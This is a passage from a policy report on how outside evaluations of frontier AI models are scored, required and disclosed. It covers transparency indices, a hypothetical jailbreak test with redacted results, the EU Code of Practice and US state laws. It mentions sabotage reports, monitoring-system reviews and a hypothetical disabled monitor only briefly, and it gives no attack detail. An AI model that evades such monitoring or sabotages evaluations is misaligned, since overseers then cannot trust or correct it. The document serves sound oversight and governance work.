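Indicator 50, "Pre-deployment risk evaluation", asks in slightly garbled English: "Are the external entities have evaluated the model pre-deployment disclosed?" Indicator 51, "External risk evaluation", asks: "Are the parties contracted to evaluated model risks disclosed?" The scoring notes, which Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* reproduces, make the demands clearer:

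| | Indicator 50 | Indicator 51 |
|---|---|---|
| What the developer must disclose | Who tested the model before release, on what terms and for what payment | How many parties of each type it contracts to evaluate risks |
| Evaluator's independence | "Significantly or fully independent", with no test of this | Not required |
| Evaluator's freedom of method | Not required | Not required |
| Publication of results | Not required, but the terms include any conditions on it | Not required |
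| Effect of a reasoned refusal to publish results | None | None |
| If there was no outside evaluation | Point, if the developer says so | Point, if the developer says it has no such contracts |

A developer can therefore earn both points without publishing any findings. In the model answer for indicator 50, METR controls the release of its results, shows them to the developer first and takes no payment. Those are good terms, but a developer that described bad terms just as clearly would also earn the point.

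Indicator 50 also has a loophole. A developer that names all its evaluators can leave out any terms a non-disclosure agreement prevents it from revealing. Since developers usually draft these agreements, they could make all the terms confidential and still earn the point. The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 already classified the contract's own terms as confidential.

### How IBM, OpenAI and Anthropic scored

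IBM earned the point on indicator 50. It said it had paid two security firms, Robust Intelligence and HiddenLayer, to attack some of its Granite models before release. It also said that the firms sent their results directly to IBM and that it had no control over those results. IBM had also given free early access to Salesforce and LMSYS Chatbot Arena, which publish rankings of models. According to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*, both shared their results privately with IBM, which could then choose not to have them published.

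OpenAI scored zero because it did not disclose the terms of the outside testing or any payments, although it named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the British and American government institutes as testers of o3 and a smaller related model, and said what they had looked for. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives Anthropic a zero for the same reason, although Anthropic had named at least six outside evaluators and published some of their findings. For instance, its system card reported that Deloitte's experts had found Claude Sonnet 4 clearly less capable than Claude Opus 4 in their tests.

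All three companies earned the point on indicator 51, though the scorers seem to have been generous to OpenAI. The indicator requires figures on all contracted parties, but the scorers accepted a passage that named the two government institutes.

IBM earned its point under the rules, and its disclosure is useful. Anyone who notices that a new Granite model is missing from a ranking now knows that IBM may have seen a poor result and withheld it. But people who read only the total score of 95 will not learn that one of those points was for disclosing that IBM can veto the publication of results.

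### When a reason earns the point

The index team generally excuses a developer for not disclosing information only if the developer does not have it. For energy, carbon and water, a developer earns the point if it explains which figures it could not get from another company, such as its supplier of computing power, and why. A developer earns no point for citing trade secrecy. Anthropic gave the same sentence about proprietary information and competitive advantage for three indicators and earned none of the three points.

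Developers also got no credit for withholding material for safety reasons. To earn the point for Indicator 49, a developer must disclose the code and prompts that would let outsiders repeat its risk tests. Anthropic said it kept some tests private because they contained dangerous information and because future models might otherwise train on them. These are two of the best reasons for secrecy, but Anthropic scored zero. IBM earned the point because its test questions were already public. IBM's tests covered topics such as explicit content, discrimination and substance abuse, while Anthropic's included work with pathogens, so IBM could publish everything at much less risk.

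Scorers can also accept a reason for one indicator and reject it for another. IBM explained that it could not compare its model before and after safety training because the earlier version was unsuitable for the benchmarks. The scorers accepted this explanation for the indicator on whether safeguards work. They rejected the same explanation for the indicator on repeating those tests, because that indicator's notes excuse only developers that do not mitigate risk at all.

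The 2023 edition dealt with withheld results more directly. Its indicator on third-party risk evaluation required an evaluator significantly or fully independent of the developer, such as an outsider who chose a different method from the developer's. The results had to be public, but the scorers could accept a justification from the developer or the evaluator for withholding part of them. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators. In 2025 the team replaced this indicator with the present two, dropping both the requirement for public results and the exception for justified withholding.

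The old indicator covered what readers most want to know, but scorers had no test for a good justification and could rely on the developer's word. The new indicators are easier to score consistently, and the question about terms and payments is an improvement. The team should have added that question and kept the one about results.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, publishes a different kind of scorecard. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Seven outside experts read the evidence and grade each company from A to F in the domains they know best, and the institute averages the grades.

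Three of the six indicators in the risk-assessment domain concern outsiders. They cover whether third-party experts check the developer's own evaluations, whether independent experts get meaningful access to a model before release, and whether the company pays people who report flaws. The institute does not mention who chooses the method or whether the results become public in its summaries of these indicators.

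The institute's survey covers independence in more detail than the transparency index does. Since the 2026 edition, the institute has asked companies about each evaluator's financial and governance ties to them and commercial dependence on them. It can therefore credit a developer for having many outside tests and judge separately how independent those tests were. However, only five of the nine companies answered the survey.

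The experts who grade companies for Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) can weigh the indicators within a domain as they like. One might forgive a developer for withholding the details of a jailbreak and another might not, but outsiders cannot tell because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Unlike a checklist, though, an expert can notice an omission nobody wrote an indicator for. One reviewer complained that companies usually fail to explain how a particular test relates to the risk it is supposed to measure.

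The two scorecards can disagree about the same company. OpenAI led the institute's risk-assessment domain in 2026, partly because of its varied outside testing, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind also received a C+. In the transparency index, OpenAI's list of outside testers had earned no points on indicator 50. The scorecards covered different models and dates, but they also used different criteria. The institute's experts credit a company for allowing outside testing, while the index team looks for the terms of that testing.

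### One release under three rules

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator to find out whether a new model's safeguards stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The evaluator makes 400 attempts with well-known tricks, and 12 succeed. It then finds a new jailbreak that succeeds in 60 of 100 attempts. It concludes that the safeguards would stop most amateurs but not a skilled attacker.

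The developer publishes the 3 per cent success rate for the known tricks and the conclusion about amateurs. It withholds the jailbreak's wording, the 60 per cent success rate and the conclusion about skilled attackers, saying that publication would help criminals. That is a good reason to withhold the wording, but a poor one to withhold the success rate and the conclusion.

The index could score this release in three ways:

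- Under a *full-publication rule*, the developer earns the point only if it publishes the whole report. It scores 0.
- Under a *stated-reasons rule*, it earns the point for publishing part of the report and giving its reasons for withholding the rest. It scores 1.
- Under a *confirmation rule*, it earns the point only if the evaluator confirms that the omissions do not change its conclusion. Here the developer has cut half of the conclusion, so an honest evaluator would refuse, and the developer scores 0.

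The differences between the rules are clearer if the developer makes other choices:

| What the developer does | Full publication | Stated reasons | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes everything, including the jailbreak | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Withholds only the wording of the jailbreak | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Also withholds the 60 per cent and half the conclusion | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Commissions no outside evaluation | 0 | 0 | 0 |

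Only the confirmation rule gives different scores to the developer with a good reason for withholding results and the one hiding a bad result. No rule gives the reckless developer in the top row a lower score than the careful one below it.

The full-publication rule favours developers whose models are too weak to produce dangerous findings. A developer could also satisfy it by asking for a two-page report, publishing that, and hearing the rest in a meeting. The index team would then see a fully published report, even if it contained almost no information.

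The stated-reasons rule favors developers with the best lawyers, because they can score well by reusing one paragraph about security and intellectual property for every release. Anthropic's repeated sentence about proprietary information shows that such a reason may reveal little about the particular omission, though Anthropic may well have meant it each time.

The confirmation rule most benefits developers whose evaluators are free to object, but also those whose evaluators are friendly. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to confirm, and the developer could persuade it to soften a draft's conclusion so that the withheld evidence no longer matters to it.

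Much would depend on exactly what the evaluator is asked. METR came close to giving this kind of confirmation in 2025, when it found the redactions in Anthropic's sabotage report justified on balance. Its November 2026 assessment of Anthropic is harder to classify. METR could have said that the redactions didn't change its conclusions, because it had seen the evidence. But it would probably also have had to say that the public version didn't give readers enough evidence to check those conclusions, and on that question Anthropic would have lost the point. A transparency score should use the question about whether readers can check the conclusions, since it concerns what the public can see.

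### A graded score

A yes-or-no point forces the scorers to treat a small, well-explained omission as either full disclosure or none. They could instead give a quarter of a point for each of four things:

1. The developer names the evaluator and discloses the payment, the terms and who controls publication.
2. The public can read the evaluation's scope and all its main conclusions.
3. The developer lists each omission, with a specific reason and a date or event after which it will publish the missing part.
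4. The evaluator publishes its own view of the omissions, which the developer cannot edit.

A developer should receive the quarter for the evaluator's statement even if the statement is unfavourable, so that the developer gains by letting the evaluator speak. Under the confirmation rule, the developer gains only if the evaluator's answer is favourable, which gives it a reason to press for a favourable answer.

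The developer that withheld only the wording of the jailbreak could earn the full point, so publishing the wording would not raise its score. The developer that also hid the 60 per cent would lose the quarter point for conclusions, and the quarter point for omissions if it gave only a general reason. It could still earn half a point by disclosing the terms and letting the evaluator object in public. That seems about right, because readers would at least know that something important was missing.

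For METR and Redwood's review of its monitoring system, OpenAI probably could not earn the quarter point for an evaluator's statement, because METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions. Under the current indicator 50, a developer that imposed such a ban on a pre-release test could earn the full point by announcing the ban.

Grading would take more work. Scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators requires 1,300 decisions, and Wan and colleagues needed a year for the 2025 edition. Dividing one indicator into four parts would add only 39 decisions, but dividing all of them would bring the total to 5,200. Scorers would also disagree more often, since a "specific reason" is harder to recognise than a named evaluator. Two developers could each score half a point for disclosing different things, one its terms and conclusions and the other its omissions and the evaluator's objections.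 The index team could limit these problems by grading only the indicators on outside evaluation and publishing the scores for the four parts separately.

### Would a zero reward dangerous disclosure?

Critics could object that denying a point to a developer with a good reason for secrecy gives it an incentive to publish something dangerous. The objection applies to this index, since Anthropic would have gained a point on indicator 49 by releasing the tests it considered too dangerous to share.

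But a company seems unlikely to publish a test on bioweapons for one point in a hundred. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle in 2025, and Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low score but have little incentive to seek a high one. Companies would face more pressure if governments or large customers demanded a minimum score.

A more realistic danger is that developers would avoid evaluations whose results they could not publish. The US National Nuclear Security Administration tests Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. It gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, to protect secret information. Under a full-publication rule, Anthropic could not earn the point for that evaluation, and would score better by inviting only evaluators who study less sensitive subjects.

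The index team could instead leave an indicator out of the total when a developer has a good reason for secrecy. A developer with 46 points would then score 46 out of 99, or 46.5 per cent, compared with 46 per cent if it received a zero for that indicator and 47 per cent if it received a point. This seems fair for one indicator, but 20 such exemptions would raise the developer's score to 57.5 per cent without any further disclosure. The graded score avoids this because a developer has to disclose something to earn each quarter of a point, and no quarter requires dangerous detail. The team can judge a reason for secrecy by the same test as any other omission from a published report.

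### A transparent developer may still be unsafe

The index team awards points for disclosure, even when a developer discloses that it has done nothing. Suppose a developer states that no outsider tested its model before release, that it has no contracts with anyone to evaluate risks, that it does not mitigate risks after training, that it takes no measures against theft of the model, and that it has no risk thresholds. According to the scoring notes, these statements would earn it all eight points on the relevant indicators, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each earned six.

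A transparency index can reasonably give a developer points for disclosing that it takes no precautions, because customers and regulators would be better off knowing this and could act on it. But a high total does not show that the developer's models are safe. IBM earned a point for disclosing the safety score a model must reach before release, and the scorers did not have to judge whether that score was high enough.

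The AI Safety Index tries to grade safety, but mostly from what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish poor transparency from poor practice and must assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Its safety grades may therefore be too low for careful developers that say little and too high for careless ones that answer the survey well.

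## What do laws and codes require?

As of December 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States requires frontier developers to let outsiders evaluate their models. The closest thing to such a requirement is a European code that developers can choose to sign. The first American requirement, a yearly audit in Illinois, begins in January 2028. Some disclosure rules already apply, and they differ in how much information goes to the public and how much goes only to a regulator.

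### The European code

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has legally required developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act classes these models as having "systemic risk", which currently means they were trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Act relatively vague about how developers should comply (CSET, 2025).

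The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Mistral and Anthropic supported it, while Meta said it would not sign. According to CSET, regulators will presume that a developer following the Code is complying with the Act. But under the Code's own objectives, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that does not sign must still satisfy the Act, but may be able to do so without an outside evaluator.

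The Code's Safety and Security chapter, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets the rules on evaluators. Before putting a model on the European market, signatories must arrange independent external evaluations of its systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. The four risks that always count as systemic are loss of control, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Few evaluators cover all four, so a developer will usually need several.

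An independent evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. It must also reach its conclusions free from the developer's control, and have contractual safeguards and a suitable conflict-of-interest policy. METR, which takes no fees, would probably qualify, and a consultancy that earns a third of its revenue from one developer probably would not. Accenture is harder to classify because it does joint business with Anthropic but may be too large to depend on it. The definition covers only dependence on the developer being evaluated, so an evaluator owned by a competitor could qualify, as it could under AEF-1.

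To qualify, evaluators must know the risk in question and have experience testing models, have proper information security, and have agreed to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The secrecy requirement gives developers some power over who counts as qualified. If a developer offered a contract that treated nearly every finding as a commercial secret and METR refused to sign, the developer could argue that METR is not adequately qualified. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, would not have to accept that argument.

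The chapter does not specify who chooses the method. Its definition of independence protects the evaluator's conclusions but not its choice of tests. The developer must give the evaluator enough time to design or adapt its tests, and must not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs to the model without the evaluator's express permission. Access must also be adequate, a requirement that Charnock and colleagues tried to make precise with their three levels. All tests, internal or external, must be reproducible and must match the effort a real attacker would make to draw out dangerous abilities. But a developer could probably meet all these conditions and still hand the evaluator a finished test to run.

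The Code gives 20 business days as an example of an appropriate evaluation period for most risks. This is not a minimum, so a shorter evaluation does not automatically breach the Code. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI models can do, told NPR that outsiders often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

A more serious gap concerns models that a company uses only internally. During development, signatories need only run lighter tests, which do not have to involve outsiders. The full assessment is due before the model goes on the market. A company could therefore use a powerful model for months before the rule on external evaluators applied to it. Apollo Research worries most about this period.

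### Two ways to do without an outsider

Signatories can skip the external evaluation in two situations. The first is when a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. For a model to qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. The model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences. Finally, the developer must know of no other change that would materially increase the risk.

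This exemption seems sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, because evaluators are scarce and should focus on the most capable models. It will rarely apply to a new flagship, which developers normally build to outperform the last one. Its weakness is that outsiders may never have tested the reference model. A model that was on the market before July 2025 can serve as the reference without such testing, and a newer one can serve once the developer has completed the full assessment and reported it to the AI Office, even though that assessment may itself have relied on the exemption.

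Small increases could therefore add up. If each of five models scored two points more than the one before it, and each served as the reference for the next, the fifth would score ten points above the original without any outside evaluation. The AI Office could stop this, since the developer has to justify every comparison to it, but only if its staff compare the new model with the first reference model as well as the latest.

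The second exemption applies when a developer cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient effort. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. An eight-week plan would leave room for both the search and the evaluation, so a developer that starts looking two weeks before launch would struggle to show that it searched early.

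This exemption resembles a proposal made during the drafting. Soder and Oueslati (March 2025) argued in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that outside assessment should be the default, and that a developer should be exempt only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They pointed out that EU law already requires outside assessment of ordinary products such as syringes and boilers, and yearly outside assessment of the largest online platforms. Small European companies that build products on these models also lack the bargaining power to demand safety evidence from the developers. They wrote that the cost would be minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training. Industry representatives opposed making outside assessment mandatory.

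The final Code includes much of the proposal, including its time period, since 20 business days are four weeks, but adds the exemption for similar models. It also leaves out the accreditation scheme for evaluators that Soder and Oueslati wanted the AI Office to set up.

There is a good case for the second exemption. Without it, a developer might have to delay a model because the few competent evaluators were busy, or give sensitive access to an incompetent one. But the exemption also gives developers a reason to search half-heartedly. A developer that offers little time, poor access and a restrictive contract may get no applicants, and the Code does not require an outsider to check whether the offer was reasonable. The AI Office could deal with this by asking to see the terms of the call and the replies, and by asking any developer that rejected every applicant to explain why.

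### What the AI Office and the public receive

Signatories send the AI Office a report on each model by the time the model goes on the market. They may redact the report only where national security law requires them to. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the risks, at least five random examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and a description of the access that outside evaluators had. The evaluators can instead send that description to the AI Office themselves. Signatories must also explain their choice of external evaluator or, if there was no external evaluation, show that one of the exemptions applied.

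The developer also supplies any available reports by the evaluators, as far as confidentiality obligations allow and provided that the evaluators keep control over publication. A restrictive contract might therefore prevent the AI Office from receiving an evaluator's report. The developer would still have to include the relevant results in its own report, so the AI Office should learn the results even if it never sees how the evaluator interpreted them.

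The public gets much less. Developers have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove anything that would weaken a safeguard or reveal sensitive commercial information without disclosing that they removed it. They do not have to publish a summary for a model that counts as similarly safe. CSET criticises these provisions for limiting outside scrutiny.

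Evaluators who test a model after its release have stronger rights. Signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, its reasoning, and the version with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for similarly safe models. Signatories must not retaliate against evaluators who behave responsibly. They cannot delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

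Thirty business days is a reasonable limit because it gives the developer about six weeks to fix a problem. The Code would be considerably stronger if the same limit applied to evaluations before release, when findings could matter most. Evaluators with early access currently have to negotiate publication rights in a contract.

### California's duty to disclose

California's SB 53 is the main American law already in force. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Act on frontier models and artificial intelligence including capacity building*. Its stricter duties apply to large developers, meaning those that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires these developers to publish a framework that describes, among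 other things, their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments, the results, and how far third-party evaluators were involved, but the law does not require an outside evaluation.

A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider was involved. If one was, the law does not require the developer to disclose the fee, the contract or who chose the tests. The law also does not define "third-party evaluator", so Accenture, METR and a subsidiary of the developer might all qualify. The transparency index's indicator on testing before release is stricter about disclosure, because a developer normally has to publish the evaluator's terms to earn the point.

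The rules on redaction are better. A developer may redact only what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law, so it may not redact a passage merely because it is embarrassing. It must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. No neutral reader checks the redactions in advance, but an investigator could later compare the published and full versions, which may make developers more careful.

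Because the law requires only summaries, however, a developer can leave out a finding without redacting anything. The main protection against such omissions is a separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. A summary that reported a safeguard's successes and omitted a known failure might well break that rule, but the state's attorney general would have to learn of the failure before enforcing it.

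Giving a model to an evaluator does not count as releasing it, so a developer can arrange early tests without publishing its report early. A model that only the company's own staff use needs no public report. For such models, large developers send summaries of their risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests.

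SB 53 also protects employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company about a serious danger. It does not list outside evaluators among those recipients, so an OpenAI engineer who told Apollo Research about a disabled monitor would have to rely on some other law for protection.

A July 2025 version of the bill included yearly third-party audits of whether developers were following their own safety protocols, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law omits these audits. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that without them the state may be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. The group cites the state's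 expert report on frontier AI, which concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" because tobacco companies had misled the public even when evidence was available.

### California's verifiers and registered auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about third-party evaluators. SB 813 creates a public designation for "independent verification organisations", an idea that Fathom had promoted. The law takes effect in January 2027 and is voluntary, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, its author. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one of these organisations. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria and the application process.

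Under SB 813, a verifier must have no "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The EU Code's test is very similar but also rules out financial dependence. SB 813 instead lets verifiers accept payment from the companies they assess at reasonable market rates, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether a verifier ensures that its financial relationships do not affect its judgement. A consultancy with one dominant client might therefore meet California's test but not the EU Code's.

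SB 813 gives evaluators more say over method than the other American laws do. Applicants propose the benchmarks, measures and methods they intend to use, and the agency considers whether the applicants can assess risks and identify suitable methods. Engineers from competing AI companies will sit alongside safety experts on the working groups that help identify standards. The engineers' knowledge will be useful, but the agency should watch for standards that suit all the companies.

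Each verifier must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance. It does not have to report what it found at any company, so the public may learn very little about the models. Developers do have one reason to hire a verifier. If someone sues over harm from a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law will be relevant, though not conclusive, evidence. A developer that hires a verifier for this reason will want a clean report, and it can choose which verifier to hire.

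AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. If the term has the same meaning in AB 1405, the registration requirement will not cover ordinary tests of a model's dangerous capabilities, and METR could continue running them without registering.

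AB 1405's rules on conflicts of interest are stricter than those in AEF-1. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek, negotiate or accept a job with the audited company while working on the audit. They also may not take on an audit if a financial, business, employment or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The job talks during METR's assessment of Anthropic would have broken the first rule if it had been a covered audit. Accenture's business group would be a serious problem under the second.

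Earlier versions of the bill barred auditors from working for the company in the 12 months before or after an audit. Unfortunately, legislators dropped both periods and kept only the ban during the audit. An auditor can hope for a job without discussing it, and a year's wait afterwards would make the job less tempting. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions can also avoid some of the law's independence rules, but they already answer to their state board.

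The auditor gives its report to the company it audited. The digest mentions no duty to publish the report, so a developer may be able to keep an unfavorable one private. Members of the public can report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, but they will find it hard to detect if they cannot read the report.

### Illinois and New York

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of AI developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026), two years before the date California considered and then abandoned.

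According to the law firm Akerman, the auditor's task is to determine whether developers are following their own stated protocols. The developer therefore writes the standard it is audited against. If its framework promises ten biological tests before every release, an auditor can check whether staff ran all ten and acted on the results. Such an audit would find a disabled safeguard or a skipped test, which none of OpenAI's four embedded evaluators is assigned to look for. But if the ten tests are too easy, the developer can pass the audit with a dangerous model. A vague framework also makes the audit easier to pass, because it contains fewer specific commitments to check.

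In Illinois, the developer also hires the auditor, as polluting plants did in Gujarat, so the state should have a second team repeat a random sample of audits.

The Illinois law sets requirements for the auditor's access and for reporting, retaining and publishing audit results, according to the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The public therefore has some right to see what an outside auditor found, which California's registry does not appear to provide. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) explains that summaries of the risks from internal use go to the state's emergency management agency.

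New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, as Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act follows much the same template as California's SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must publish a safety framework, but according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the act does not require the yearly independent audits that Illinois does. Akerman criticizes both California and New York for lacking a clear way to verify that developers are following the frameworks they publish.

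### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump presented an accord signed by executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor what their systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the companies' safety practices. NPR called these steps voluntary and took the accord as a sign that the government would not impose regulation for now.

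The accord does not specify how the reviews should work, so the companies can decide what "independent" means. The embedded assessments that OpenAI linked to the accord include Goodfire's, but Goodfire would struggle to meet any of the definitions of independence in the proposed standards.

The accord's promise is vague but can still be useful, because six rival companies have publicly accepted that an outsider should examine their safety practices, and it would now be awkward for any of them to refuse entirely. But each could keep the promise by hiring a friendly consultancy for a week and leaving its report unpublished. The accord does not make outside evaluations mandatory or set how extensive they must be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators need laws that do both.

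### Should the law demand publication or a report to a regulator?

The EU and California made nearly opposite choices about disclosure. Under the EU Code, a regulator receives almost everything and the public may receive a short summary. In California, the public receives a summary of every release by a large developer, but no state body routinely receives the full evaluation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also contrasts California's public reports with the AI Act's disclosures to regulators.

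In the earlier example, a developer's safeguards stopped 97 per cent of attempts with well-known tricks but failed against a new jailbreak in 60 of 100 attempts. If the developer had signed the Code, it would have to give both results to the AI Office. It could leave the second out of any public summary on the grounds that disclosure would weaken the safeguard, and readers would not know that anything was missing. In California, the developer could fairly redact the wording of the jailbreak but would have to explain why. It would be harder to justify redacting the 60 per cent failure rate as "necessary" for public safety. If the developer simply left that figure out of the summary, the omission might be misleading enough to break the law, but no official would have a copy of the evaluation to check the summary against.

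The strongest reason for reporting to a regulator is that it can receive dangerous details and trade secrets, and can act on them. Developers may also write more frankly for a small, confidential readership. If everything they wrote became public, their lawyers would probably shorten it, and some companies might avoid commissioning tests that could produce awkward results.

A confidential report is of little use if the regulator lacks the staff to check it. The experts who led the drafting of the EU chapter expected it to apply to about 5 to 15 developers. Signatories generally have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months, so 15 developers would send at least 30 reports a year. If each were as long as Anthropic's August risk report, at 186 pages, the total would be about 5,600 pages. A few people could read that much, but they could not also rerun the tests or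 look for what was missing. The same experts recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff and warned that the computing threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years.

Publication brings in many more readers, including academics, competitors, journalists and the small companies that Soder and Oueslati worry about. Some of them will find mistakes, as critics of METR's time horizons did. Publication also gives the public the evidence it needs to judge whether a regulator is doing its job, which protects against a regulator that is lazy or whose government would rather not upset the industry.

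The law should therefore require disclosure to both the regulator and the public, and existing texts already contain most of the necessary wording. The regulator should get the unredacted report, as under the EU Code. The public should get the scope, the main results and the evaluator's conclusions, and developers should describe and justify every redaction, as in California. Legislators would need to add that leaving a serious finding out of a summary counts as a redaction, so that developers have to explain it. They should also let the evaluator send its report directly to the regulator, which would otherwise learn about the evaluation mainly from the developer, the party with the most reason to soften it.

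That would take developers some time and require them to give up some commercial secrecy. It would not force them to publish a jailbreak or a training method, and the largest developers already produce much of the material for their system cards and risk reports.

In the table, a dash marks a point that the official or legal summaries leave open.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Is outside evaluation required? | Who counts as independent? | Who sets the method? | What becomes public, and what may stay private? |
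|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, published July 2025; the AI Act's own duties have applied since August 2025 | Yes for signatories before market release, with two exemptions | No financial, operational or management dependence on the developer | Not settled; quality rules apply to all tests | Nearly unredacted report to the AI Office; public summary only where necessary |
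| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No, but large developers must disclose the extent of outside involvement | No definition | No rule | Public summaries; redactions on listed grounds, with reasons |
| California SB 813 | Takes effect January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | No | No operational or management dependence; fees at market rates allowed | The verifier proposes its methods to the state | Verifier's yearly report on methods and funding, not on findings |
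| California AB 1405 | Registry due by 1 January 2029 | No | No job talks during the audit; no relationship likely to impair independence | — | Report goes to the audited company |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits begin 1 January 2028 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit | An independent third party; details — | The developer's own protocols are the standard | Rules on publishing audit results; details — |
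| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | No yearly independent audit | — | — | Public safety framework, on a template close to California's |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, signed 29 September 2026 | Promised, not legally required | "Independent", without a definition | Not specified | — |
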